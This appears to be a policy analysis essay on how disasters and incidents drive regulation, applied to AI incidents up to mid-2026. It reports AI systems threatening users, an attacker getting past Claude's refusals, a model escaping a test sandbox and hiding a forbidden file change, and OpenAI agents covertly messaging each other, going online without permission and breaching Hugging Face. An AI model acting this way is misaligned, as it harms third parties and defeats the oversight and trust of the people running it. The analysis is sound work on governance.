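The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this in 1984. He argued that noticing problems, working out solutions and choosing among them go on separately and in no fixed order, and he called these activities streams. Problems compete for officials' attention. Meanwhile, researchers, lobbyists and officials develop proposals, often for years and sometimes with a different problem in mind. Politics changes separately, with elections and shifts in the public mood. Major change becomes possible when a problem, a workable proposal and willing politicians come together, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) says that most windows close before anyone has used them.

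A policy can take longer to write than an incident holds attention. Suppose a warehouse fire keeps a town council interested in fire safety for 10 weeks, but a workable rule on sprinklers takes 40 weeks to draft, cost and negotiate. The council can pass the rule in time only if somebody began work at least 30 weeks before the fire. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists. If so, a frightening AI incident that nobody knows how to prevent could lose politicians' attention sooner than a milder one with an obvious remedy.

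The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill fits this account well. In March 1989 the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress over oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The act banned some tankers from the Sound and phased in double hulls (AI Impacts, *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023). Shipowners had until 2015 to finish replacing single-hulled tankers, so the law was still taking effect long after the spill had left the news. But the spill did little for other causes, and AI Impacts judges that the growing concern about climate change at the time was mostly unrelated to it.

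Kingdon's theory is hard to prove wrong. An analyst can usually find a proposal and a willing politician behind a law that passed, and can conclude that one of them was missing when no law passed. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the theory, but they acknowledge that researchers have not defined its main concepts consistently. A better test would be to list the available proposals and their sponsors before an incident, then see which proposals became law.

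### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for anything that drew attention to a problem, from a disaster to a politician's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the concept easier to measure. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, and affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get.

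Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He looked for changes in how people understood a problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. He also analysed *New York Times* stories about earthquakes and hurricanes from 1990 to 2002 to see whether they discussed policy or only details such as wind speeds. He did not treat a new law as enough to show learning, because legislators often respond to a disaster by giving existing programmes more money without asking whether they work.

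Aviation security changed greatly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but governments learned much less from earthquakes and hurricanes. Specialists agree that strengthening buildings and controlling development on floodplains before a disaster is better than paying for the damage afterwards, and one estimate put the benefit at four dollars for every dollar spent. Yet Birkland reports that between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal grant programme for such work spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. States could get the grants only after a disaster had struck.

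In 2000, Congress created a fund for work done before disasters. But in 2001 the Bush administration ended Project Impact, which helped communities prepare. That year an earthquake did relatively little damage in Seattle, where the project had been especially active. The project's supporters credited it, though it was too new for firm evidence that it had helped. After September 11, officials put terrorism first, and Birkland thinks much of the earlier progress on natural hazards was lost.

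Politicians have reasons to prefer disaster relief over prevention. Voters can see a government cheque but not the damage that a stronger roof prevented, and few people campaign for stronger roofs. Prevention also depends on thousands of local governments, which turn to other things once a town has recovered.

Learning from one disaster can leave a country worse prepared for another. Birkland (2009) points out that the American government remade much of its emergency management after September 11, and that Hurricane Katrina exposed the government's weakness in 2005. Legislators may therefore need to experience more than one event. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events seldom created an opportunity for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem did. This gives some support to the idea that the effects of incidents accumulate, but it also makes it harder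 to say which incident led to a law.

### From letters to inspectors

Politicians who want to be seen to act have several options, and the cheapest ones oblige nobody to change.

| Response | What it requires of a company | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or public statement | Nothing, though silence may embarrass it | The company sends a polite reply |
| Hearing or inquiry | Answers, sometimes under oath | Nobody acts on the findings |
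| Voluntary pledge | Whatever it has promised | The company drops the promise when it becomes expensive |
| Binding rule without inspection | Compliance | Nobody checks |
| Binding rule with inspectors and penalties | Compliance, or a fine or closure | The government cuts the inspectors' budget, or the rule covers the wrong danger |

Early steps such as hearings and inquiries can still matter. A congressional hearing made public the official estimate of future 737 MAX crashes, and an inquiry can produce the proposal on which a later law is based. But counting letters and hearings does not measure how well people are protected.

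A binding response to an incident can still be poorly thought out. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland gives the example of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after September 11 with almost no analysis. He also thinks it is common for reports to state the obvious or protect officials, and he calls such reports "fantasy learning documents". His example of real learning is the *Columbia* inquiry, after which NASA inspected heat shields more closely and took steps to stop foam from damaging the shuttle's wings.

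### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut itself down. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling, so part of the reactor core melted.

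The Three Mile Island accident was a limited harm because it wrecked the reactor, and arguably also a near miss because it could have released much more radiation. About two million people in the area received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Under the usual cautious assumption that even tiny doses carry a proportional risk, that would cause about one extra cancer death among them.

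In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and officials could have presented this as proof that the safeguards held. But for four days, neither they nor the plant's managers knew how serious the accident was. Around 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

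Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) took more than 150 depositions and reported in October. It found that after years without evident harm to any member of the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough had become a conviction. Engineers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, which automatic equipment has to deal with in seconds. They had paid much less attention to combinations of small faults, which are more common and where the response depends on the operators' understanding.

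The commission also found that an earlier near miss had changed nothing. Operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling during an accident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, wrote that luck had prevented a serious accident and urged that operators get clear instructions. He correctly saw the event as a sign of vulnerability, but nobody had sent the instructions by the time the core melted at Three Mile Island thirteen months later.

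This time the NRC responded strongly. It overhauled operator training and required plants to report significant events immediately to a centre staffed around the clock. It also put at least two inspectors at every plant and moved its enforcement staff into a separate office. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* reports that the inspectors are still there, so this part of the reform has outlasted the alarm by more than four decades.

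The nuclear industry also responded, forming the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The commission had recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence. INPO inspected plants and shared the results among the companies that owned them. A company with a badly run plant therefore faced pressure from the others, which knew that another accident anywhere could hurt them all.

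Some of these remedies predated the accident. The government had first authorised resident inspectors in 1977, and AI Impacts concludes that the accident reinforced regulation that was already becoming stricter. INPO, however, was a new body, and the commission's work took only six months. A fast, capable inquiry can evidently develop proposals while politicians are still paying attention, so an incident can lead to reform even if no finished plan exists when it happens.

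The accident's effect on public opinion was less clear than its effect on the rules. Support for building more nuclear plants had already slipped during the 1970s. It fell sharply after the accident and partly recovered within months, but during the 1980s a lasting majority came to oppose new plants. By the mid-2020s, most Americans again favoured nuclear power.

The response to the Three Mile Island accident may have been excessive. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney objects that official investigators assumed an accident with no detectable radiation harm to the public was intolerable. New rules raised the cost of nuclear power, and no new American plant began construction for decades. Where coal stations supplied the electricity instead, their smoke probably killed far more people than the accident did. But utilities had cancelled many planned reactors before 1979, so the accident was only partly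 to blame.

The partial meltdown was also good evidence that meltdowns were more likely than a major government study had estimated. The study had put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Even if all 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979 had been running for ten years, that estimate would have implied less than a 4% chance of any meltdown by then. The containment, however, had worked well. Better training and reporting were a proportionate response to this evidence. Giving up on new reactors also required judging whether the alternatives were safer, which the accident could not settle.

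Others thought the response was too weak because the commission had not proposed protection for whistleblowers or a larger role for the public. The commission itself worried that companies would mistake compliance for safety. It warned that the regulations were already so complex that they could make plants less safe, and the NRC then added many more. The NRC says its changes reduced the risk to the public. Although the NRC is judging its own work, the country has not had another commercial reactor accident as serious.

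### Panic and neglect

In 2017, a working group set up by the World Bank described the world's approach to pandemics as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments find large sums during an outbreak and then let their preparations lapse. But SARS, a lung disease that made more than 8,000 people ill in 2002–04 and killed more than 770, did lead to change. In 2005, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) strengthened the rules that require countries to report outbreaks. SARS helped them complete a revision they had first requested in 1995.

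The Ebola epidemic in West Africa led the US Congress to approve $5.4 billion in emergency money in December 2014. In April 2016, when Zika was spreading and Congress had not yet agreed to fund a response, the White House diverted $510 million of the Ebola money to it. Emergency money can buy a stock of masks, but a laboratory can't keep virologists on staff if it only has money to pay them during epidemics.

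DeLeo and colleagues measured political attention to outbreaks by counting mentions of the diseases in the official record of Congress and in *The New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. The 2014 Ebola epidemic clearly increased newspaper coverage, but the increase in Congress was too small to distinguish from chance. Congress still approved the Ebola money, so counting mentions can miss a policy response. Earlier research had also found fairly robust policy change after bird flu and Ebola, so "neglect" doesn't describe everything that happened between outbreaks.

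COVID-19 drew far more attention than any of the earlier diseases, although it hardly fits Birkland's definition. It spread over weeks and affected the whole world, and health officials knew about it before most of the public did. His definition may describe earthquakes and plane crashes better than it predicts which events will dominate politics. This matters for AI because a company may know about an incident days or weeks before anyone else.

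On 6 March 2020, Congress approved its first funding for the health response, $8.3 billion. Three weeks later it approved a $2 trillion economic relief package, about 240 times as much. By mid-August it had passed 11 laws in response to the pandemic, and DeLeo and colleagues found that none was designed to prevent a similar crisis. The laws paid for tests, treatment, wages and loans, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes.

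It would be unfair to call this complacency, because people needed money for rent in April 2020 and plans for the next pandemic could wait. In December 2022, Congress passed a preparedness law that created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. A better sign of complacency is how much governments spend on preparedness once an emergency is over. If there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that needs another $2 trillion in relief, the expected cost is $20 billion a year. A programme that reduced that chance by a tenth would be worth $2 billion a year, even ignoring the deaths.

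International preparations were further along in 2026 than before COVID-19, but still incomplete. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. They left its most disputed part, on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them, to a separate annex. Countries could not start ratifying the agreement until they had settled the annex. The agreement gives the WHO no power to enforce it. The United States took no part, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

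### Conditions for an international agreement

People who hope that an AI incident will lead to a treaty often cite Chernobyl. The reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions. Researchers have suggested five conditions that make such a result more likely: an international body that can bring governments together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with similar interests, and a ready remedy. The table gives rough judgements for six events.

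| Event | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Shared interests | Remedy ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Mostly domestic | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits on chemicals in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions in 1986 |
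| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Stronger reporting rules in 2005 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | Weak | Partly | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Weak | Partly | Binding agreement in 2025, without enforcement |

The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 make the most useful comparison, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed for both. Three Mile Island exposed failings that the United States could correct at home. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Swedish workers had detected the radiation. No rule had obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours, which gave them an obvious grievance.

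An incident that produces no treaty can still lay much of the groundwork for the response to the next one. Three Mile Island sped up the IAEA's plans for teams that review safety at a plant when its government invites them, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes*. By 1985 the IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and providing assistance, the subjects of the two conventions it drafted after Chernobyl. Nuclear operators around the world then copied INPO's system of inspecting one another.

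The ozone agreement required more of its members than the Chernobyl conventions did. Members had to phase out profitable chemicals, and trade sanctions discouraged other countries from staying out. The chemical company DuPont had opposed regulation for years but came to support it once the company had alternatives to sell. The Chernobyl conventions oblige governments to report accidents and make it easier to ask for help. They don't limit how anyone builds or runs a reactor, which may be why governments could agree on them so quickly.

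COVID-19 counts against treating the five conditions as strict requirements. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, yet most of them eventually adopted a weak agreement. Fukushima is ambiguous because the Chernobyl conventions already covered notification and assistance, leaving less to negotiate.

Six famous events are too few to establish much about five conditions that could combine in 32 ways. Analysts may also be tempted to infer that governments' interests were aligned from the fact that they signed an agreement. The conditions are more useful as a checklist before an incident. For example, AI has no international body with the IAEA's combination of technical staff, inspectors and long-standing members from rival blocs. Investigators could trace fallout to a Soviet reactor, but governments might argue for months about whether an AI system, its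 developer or a criminal using it had caused a power cut.

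## AI incidents before July 2026 and the dispute over warning shots

By the time OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI systems had threatened users, helped spies and thieves break into government networks, and escaped a test environment. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that people had ignored nearly all the warning signs of the previous nine months. It suggests that the July breach drew attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance. Governments did respond to several of the earlier incidents, but mostly in ways that required very little of AI companies.

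### A chatbot that became a joke

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney. It told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and threatened several users. The people it had talked to raised the alarm by publishing the conversations. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and limited each conversation to five questions.

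The limit made such conversations rarer, and Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats. But Microsoft had not shown why the model produced them. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the writer Gwern recalls that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. People set Sydney's remarks to music and shared memes about the chatbot. By 2024, one of Meta's models could imitate Sydney on request, and hardly anyone found this alarming.

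Sydney stayed famous after people were no longer alarmed by it, so a count of mentions would have been a poor measure of concern. Its effect on policy is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had come out ten weeks earlier and had already increased politicians' attention to AI.

### Two break-ins with Claude's help

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to spy on organisations, and concluded that the hackers almost certainly worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the work in the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

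Anthropic's announcement on 13 November mixed alarm with reassurance. The company had banned the accounts, notified victims and improved its detection, but it expected such attacks to become more effective. It also argued that it should keep releasing capable models because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. That may be right, but Anthropic did not estimate which side would gain more from these releases.

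American politicians responded mainly with questions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify at a hearing on 17 December that would also cover quantum and cloud computing. Senators Hassan and Ernst, from opposing parties, asked the National Cyber Director which agencies were investigating and when Anthropic had told the government. MeriTalk reported that they wanted answers by 9 January. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes the campaign as all but forgotten by the new year. But it gives no count of news stories, and at least some journalists still mentioned the campaign in late February when reporting on a break-in in Mexico.

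The Israeli company Gambit Security found that an attacker had used Claude to get into Mexican government networks from December onwards. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first flagged the requests as potentially malicious, but the attacker eventually got around its refusals. This was a limited harm on a very large scale, and Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the data.

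Part of the attack was also a near miss. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a May report by the security company Dragos on a break-in at a large Mexican water utility. Claude had identified the systems that control the utility's physical equipment and planned a way to reach them, although the attackers had not set out to attack those systems. If the plan had worked, it could have caused physical damage.

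Several organisations offered reassurance about the Mexican breach, and some of it conflicted with Gambit's findings. Anthropic banned the accounts and said a newer model could disrupt such misuse. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's improper requests, but Gambit reported that ChatGPT had given useful advice. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that the attacker had taken administrative control of the infrastructure that runs Jalisco's IT. Outsiders had to decide whether to believe agencies with a motive to deny the breach or a security company that announced $61 million in funding on the same day.

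In March, Valverde (2026) wrote in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* that the breach was increasing pressure on the Mexican authorities to adopt stricter security. Stricter security would help keep out any intruder, but it would place no requirements on AI companies. Gambit delayed its full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. By then, journalists had a newer and more dramatic story about Claude to cover.

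### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok posted many of them on Musk's social network, X. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under a 2023 law. X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

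In March and April, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked 1,087 American adults how they felt about the incident. The question mentioned at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. The largest group, 34%, expressed outrage or disgust, while 13% had not heard of the incident. These answers are evidence of concern, but not that people were already thinking about the incident, because the interviewers had just described the images.

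### The model that emailed a researcher

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company also disclosed that an early version had escaped a sandbox, a closed-off computer meant to contain it during a test. A researcher found out when the model sent them an email.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* treats Claude Mythos's escape from confinement as a clear sign that models could break out and act without human initiative. This is only partly right, because a simulated user had told the model to try to escape, as *How scary is Claude Mythos?* explains. But the model then posted about its success on several obscure public websites without being asked, Futurism reports.

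Anthropic's reassurance was unusually specific. A footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's report on the model, explains that the model had not fully escaped, because it had not shown it could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers it would need to copy to run elsewhere. Readers could learn from this how far the model got in one test, but not how far a later model would get.

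The government's response to Mythos was much larger than its response to the espionage campaign. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In a 13 May letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), 35 members of Congress from both parties asked for a plan to handle the large number of software flaws that such models would find. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that companies might have to prove new models safe before release, as drug makers do.

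The White House then retreated, calling off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony on 21 May (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning to object, even though the order only invited companies to show the government their models before release. On 2 June, Trump issued a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS doubts that the order changed much, because most of the major developers had already agreed to let the government test their models.

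Later that month, the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reached an agreement with the government after 18 days of negotiation. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports that five senators later complained about the secrecy of the process. The order was binding, but it concerned a newly found way around the models' safeguards, so it was at most an indirect response to the April disclosure.

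### Which signals officials ignored

The claim that nearly all the signals went unheeded is therefore wrong about Mythos as a whole. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* does not mention the meeting with the banks, the letter from Congress, the executive order or the suspension. It also exaggerates the lack of response to the espionage campaign by leaving out the senators' letter, although a hearing and some letters are the easiest responses a politician can make. It counts a report of 1 July about a largely automated ransomware group as a missed signal, but officials had only a few weeks to respond before news coverage shifted to the Hugging Face breach.

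The essay is more convincing if it means that officials overlooked one particular danger. Almost all of them responded to what Mythos could do for a hacker. The letter from Congress made seven detailed requests, none of them about models escaping from tests. In late April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to consider what a capable model might do by itself when given a difficult goal and imperfect restraints.

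Anthropic made two alarming disclosures about the same model on the same day. It announced the model's hacking ability separately but disclosed its escape only in a 244-page document, and officials responded to the hacking ability. This gives some support to the essay's explanation that an event gets attention when an authoritative source stresses it. But the two disclosures also differed in other ways. The escape had hurt nobody, and the model had been following an instruction when it got out. The hacking ability threatened banks, which had for years been discussing with the Treasury what would happen if the main payment systems failed (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). Anthropic had also held back a product it could have sold widely, which made its warning more convincing.

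The espionage campaign counts against the explanation. Anthropic gave it a dedicated announcement and called it the first case of its kind, yet by the essay's own account people soon forgot it. Grok's images also count against the explanation, because regulators acted without any encouragement from xAI. Those regulators could point to identifiable victims and, in Britain, to a law already in force. An authoritative warning probably helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to act.

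### Whether a clear warning will ever come

Some people who fear advanced AI doubt that any event will settle the matter in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each acted independently at that rate, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups, but only three of the eight groups did anything. Each student saw the others looking calm and tried to look calm too.

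Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual tasks) would have no such signal, because experts could always dispute what a new result meant.

The essay discusses when people will feel free to say that such AI is close, rather than what makes legislators act, but the same embarrassment could keep an official quiet after an incident. It is probably a weaker obstacle now, because worried politicians who have seen the polls from the autumn of 2026 know that others share their worry. One reader of the essay added that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise rehearse for an AI incident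 without waiting for a perfect alarm.

Gwern objects that waiting for a warning shot is circular, because people are promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. He also expects the early failures of weak systems to look clumsy or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill you, and the Sydney chatbot fits that description well.

People can avoid this circularity by stating in advance what would count as evidence. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that a company's models are dangerous. Before a test, she writes down that a dangerous model would be ten times as likely as a harmless one to hide a forbidden change to a file. If a model then hides one, she should raise her estimate to about 9%, however silly the incident looks. Futurism reports that Mythos Preview did something like this in one test. She would have treated that as a warning, but someone who had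 made no such commitment could easily have dismissed it.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to waiting for warning shots on practical grounds and also on moral ones, because it means hoping for a disaster. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), she argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped paying attention.

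Elmore's own example of a warning shot that worked is ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and become a campaigner. She had studied what it would mean for a computer to talk, so she was ready to be alarmed. Her account explains less well why Grok's images disgusted people who had no theory of AI. They could see what was wrong without any preparation, though their disgust didn't necessarily make them worry about more powerful systems.

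Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), think this gap will persist. They expect any disaster that people survive to come from an AI much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, so people may learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, companies could argue that the world needs better AI to fight diseases. Something similar happened after the Mythos announcement, when government agencies and companies scrambled to get access to the model. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians already wanted one. They cite the September 11 attacks, after which the United States invaded Iraq, as some officials had already wanted to do.

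The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he predicted that before any catastrophe there would be plenty of visible failures, such as AI assistants that threaten their users and AI employees that embezzle money and cover it up. He thought that requiring a warning shot to persuade half of all sceptics was too strict a test, since even COVID-19 would probably fail it for pandemics. Smaller events can add up. If each one persuaded 10% of the remaining sceptics, seven would persuade 52% of the original group. The total would be lower if the most easily persuaded people changed their minds first, or if everyone got used to such events.

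Christiano also warned that developers might gradually eliminate the visible failures and be left with only those in which an AI system deceives people and bides its time. In that case, a company could truthfully announce many fixes in a row before the worst failure occurred.

Others argue that incidents matter because they make it politically easier to act. Legislators may look alarmist if they regulate because of a forecast, but sensible if they respond to a failure that has already happened. The months after the Mythos announcement partly support this argument. Mythos seems to have made strict rules much easier to propose but only a little easier to adopt. An administration hostile to regulation discussed treating AI models like new drugs, and more than 60 of the president's allies called for mandatory testing, but industry objections were enough to delay even a voluntary scheme.

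### Eight criteria and the Mexican breach

To make such predictions more systematic, researchers at MIRI propose eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action against the danger of superintelligence. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the Mexican breach meets them.

| Criterion | What it requires | The Mexican breach | When an observer could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
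| Likely | The event is plausible | Met, since it happened | In advance |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Probably met | In advance, but only roughly |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak: stolen records and no visible disruption | Partly in advance |
| Sudden | People experience a single moment | Not met: the details came out in February, April and May | On disclosure |
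| Unexpected | It surprises the audience | Weak: Anthropic had disclosed a similar campaign in November | On disclosure |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Partly met: Gambit had the conversations with Claude, but some agencies denied any breach | Partly on disclosure |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Little sign of it | Only afterwards |
| Response availability | A well-formed policy has well-placed advocates | Met for network security, less clearly for AI companies | In advance |

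The criteria give the right answer, since the breach led to no effective action against superintelligence, but not all of them help to predict this. Any incident that has already happened meets the likelihood criterion. Backlash is almost the same as the outcome, so saying that a failed warning shot produced no backlash mostly restates the failure. The same is partly true of calling an event "visceral", if that only means people noticed it.

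That criterion is more useful when it refers to something observable, such as disruption to daily life. In 2015, a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but it led the company to shut down a pipeline, and Americans queued for petrol. The MIRI researchers infer that inconvenience to ordinary people matters more than technical sophistication, though Americans presumably also noticed more because the people affected were American.

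Suddenness, surprise, attribution and the availability of a response are the most useful factors for prediction, because an observer can largely judge them before governments react. They also help explain why Mythos drew a larger response than the Mexican breach, even though Mythos had harmed nobody. Anthropic announced it on a single day, its abilities surprised many officials, and AI was clearly responsible. Governments were already testing new models, which gave officials a response to build on. But the reaction was mostly a rush to use Mythos for defence, which is what the MIRI researchers expect when an incident produces no backlash.

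When two incidents are compared in hindsight, it is easy to choose judgements that fit the responses that followed. "Unexpected" is especially easy to adjust, because specialists had predicted automated hacking for years while most of the public had not. It would be fairer to score each new incident within a day of its disclosure, specify whose surprise counts, and record the expected response before governments decide what to do.

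## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and the response

The breach of Hugging Face is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have all published accounts of it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in released products and intended the models to work without internet access. The AI agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) left messages for one another, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's research network.

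The agents took some private data and login details from Hugging Face and used other people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

A team at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, when agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

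OpenAI reports that the people who led the July repair did not know about the messages or what they meant. This resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, because one part of the company had a warning that never reached the people who had to decide whether to restart the tests. It is better evidence of structural secrecy at an AI company than the complaints of former researchers, but it is only one case, and it comes from OpenAI's investigation of itself.

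Someone who knew about the crash but not the messages could reasonably have thought that the repair had worked. With the messages included, the timeline looks much worse. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May and began stopping the tests 54 days later, on 19 July, after a security alert. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running such monitoring on these tests. The claim is plausible but probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, since OpenAI had studied the breach in detail before checking whether its monitors would catch it.

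### From the first disclosure to the second pause

Hugging Face made the first announcement on 16 July, saying an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. The advice gave users something to do while the company was still working out the extent of the damage.

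OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible and described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which suggested that they had no wider aims. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on, according to Fortune. The company then promised a full technical report.

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

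On 28 July, OpenAI published an update with the reassurance that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. More alarmingly, the update also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the breach, and a few more during other tests. The next day, a reporter asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether there might be more. He replied, "There could be, yeah," according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026).

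Anthropic then found similar cases in its own records. This made it harder to dismiss the breach as one company's carelessness. It also partly shielded OpenAI from blame, since a failure can look less like one company's fault when others share it.

On 5 August, two OpenAI employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They said the agents had been leaving one another messages for months, and they made a point of describing the fixes along with the problems. Forlini reports that many people praised OpenAI's candour, while many who watched the video found the details more unsettling than they had expected, which suggests that frank reassurance can increase both trust and alarm.

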